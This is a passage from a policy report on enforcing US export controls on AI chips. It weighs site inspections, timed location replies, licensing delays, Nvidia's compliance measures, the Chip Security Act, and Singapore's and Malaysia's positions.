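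That is a strong result for finding missing chips, although it depends on the simulation's assumptions about how smugglers behave. It does not show that inspections would discover a forbidden remote customer, because in that case no chip has moved. The researchers also looked at video inspections, chips sent in by post, inventory software and other ways to find a chip's location. They concluded that only physical inspections and timed replies were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable enough.

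Licensing is the most expensive safeguard for honest buyers, who may lose months of computing time. A $300,000 server with a five-year life loses about $15,000 of its value if it sits idle for 90 days. This overstates the loss for a buyer that pays only on delivery, but a start-up that has promised computing power to its customers could lose more. The clear advantage of licensing is that it already applies to operators whose chips arrived years ago, because they need a licence to keep serving Chinese-headquartered firms above the threshold.

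### How chip makers and lawmakers would combine them

On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips will have to use Fleet Intelligence, a check that had been optional. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, the company will also keep visiting customers' sites after shipment and is applying the new remote-access rules worldwide. Huang told the Senate that Nvidia wants the government involved because smuggling is too complex for one company to stop.

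This combination would address several weaknesses that Megaspeed exposed. Stanciuc writes that the tool's records feed BIS audits and that the new chief compliance officer will report to the board as well as to Huang. But the tool covers just over 100,000 chips so far, while Megaspeed alone reportedly imported about 136,000. The requirement also leaves out buyers that are not cloud companies, such as the Indian drug maker, and Nvidia would still be checking its own customers.

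The strongest argument in Congress for the Chip Security Act is that BIS cannot see where chips go after the first export. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told AI Frontiers that the agency has no reliable way to know. Senator Scott made the political case at Huang's hearing, saying that if advanced chips are going to China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

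Supporters disagree about how much choice to leave to companies. Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* favours letting each exporter pick physical checks or software, because companies know their own products. That works if the options are about equally good, but the bill would also let the Commerce Department accept a company's own statement, which is unlikely to expose four of the five patterns in the table. The 2025 version usefully added a duty on exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Under such a duty, Nvidia might have had to tell BIS about the crates it could not open.

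CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* responds to fears of back doors by saying the bill forbids mechanisms "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". But the clause it quotes only prevents the bill from being read as requiring such mechanisms, so a company could still build one.

### What host governments and researchers want

Singapore's ministries are asking Washington for "trusted access" for local companies, according to AsiaOne. Their strongest argument is that legitimate businesses in Singapore need advanced chips and should not lose them because of what other companies did. The ministries also promise to act against firms that break Singapore's laws, as prosecutors did in the server fraud case. In effect, they would combine local enforcement with faster access for buyers that officials have already vetted.

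The complaint about treating a whole country as risky is partly justified. *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) points out that the November rule doesn't give the evidence for choosing each of its five destinations. But the US government has reason to worry about Singapore and Malaysia in particular, given Megaspeed and the gap in Malaysia's trade figures.

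Since July 2025, Malaysia has required companies to get a Malaysian permit to export high-performance American AI chips or send them through the country. The government wanted to stop traders from using Malaysia as a route for illicit goods. The permit creates a record of movements that US export filings do not capture. Malaysian customs can seize a shipment that lacks one, but someone who describes the servers as ordinary parts can avoid this system too.

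Policy researchers mostly want to use cheap checks to decide where to carry out expensive inspections. Avellar and Grunewald would examine a buyer's ownership before the sale, use timed replies after delivery, and order a video or on-site inspection when something looks wrong. CSET favours a similar sequence, mainly because location checks would generate leads and make smuggling more expensive even if some smugglers evaded them. This is the most convincing use of a small inspection budget, provided that inspectors also visit some sites where nothing looks wrong. Otherwise, a well-run data centre serving a forbidden remote customer would never trigger a visit.

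Grunewald would go further and let audits replace some licences. BIS could exempt certain exports from licensing if the importer hired an approved auditor. Honest buyers would get their chips sooner, and the number of inspectors would grow with the market. This would appeal to a buyer in Singapore that now faces a 90-day wait. It would be risky for BIS while importers choose their own auditors, because a front company could hire a lenient one and avoid review by a licence officer. If BIS assigned the auditors and still required a licence for a buyer's first order, it could offer the faster route with much less risk.
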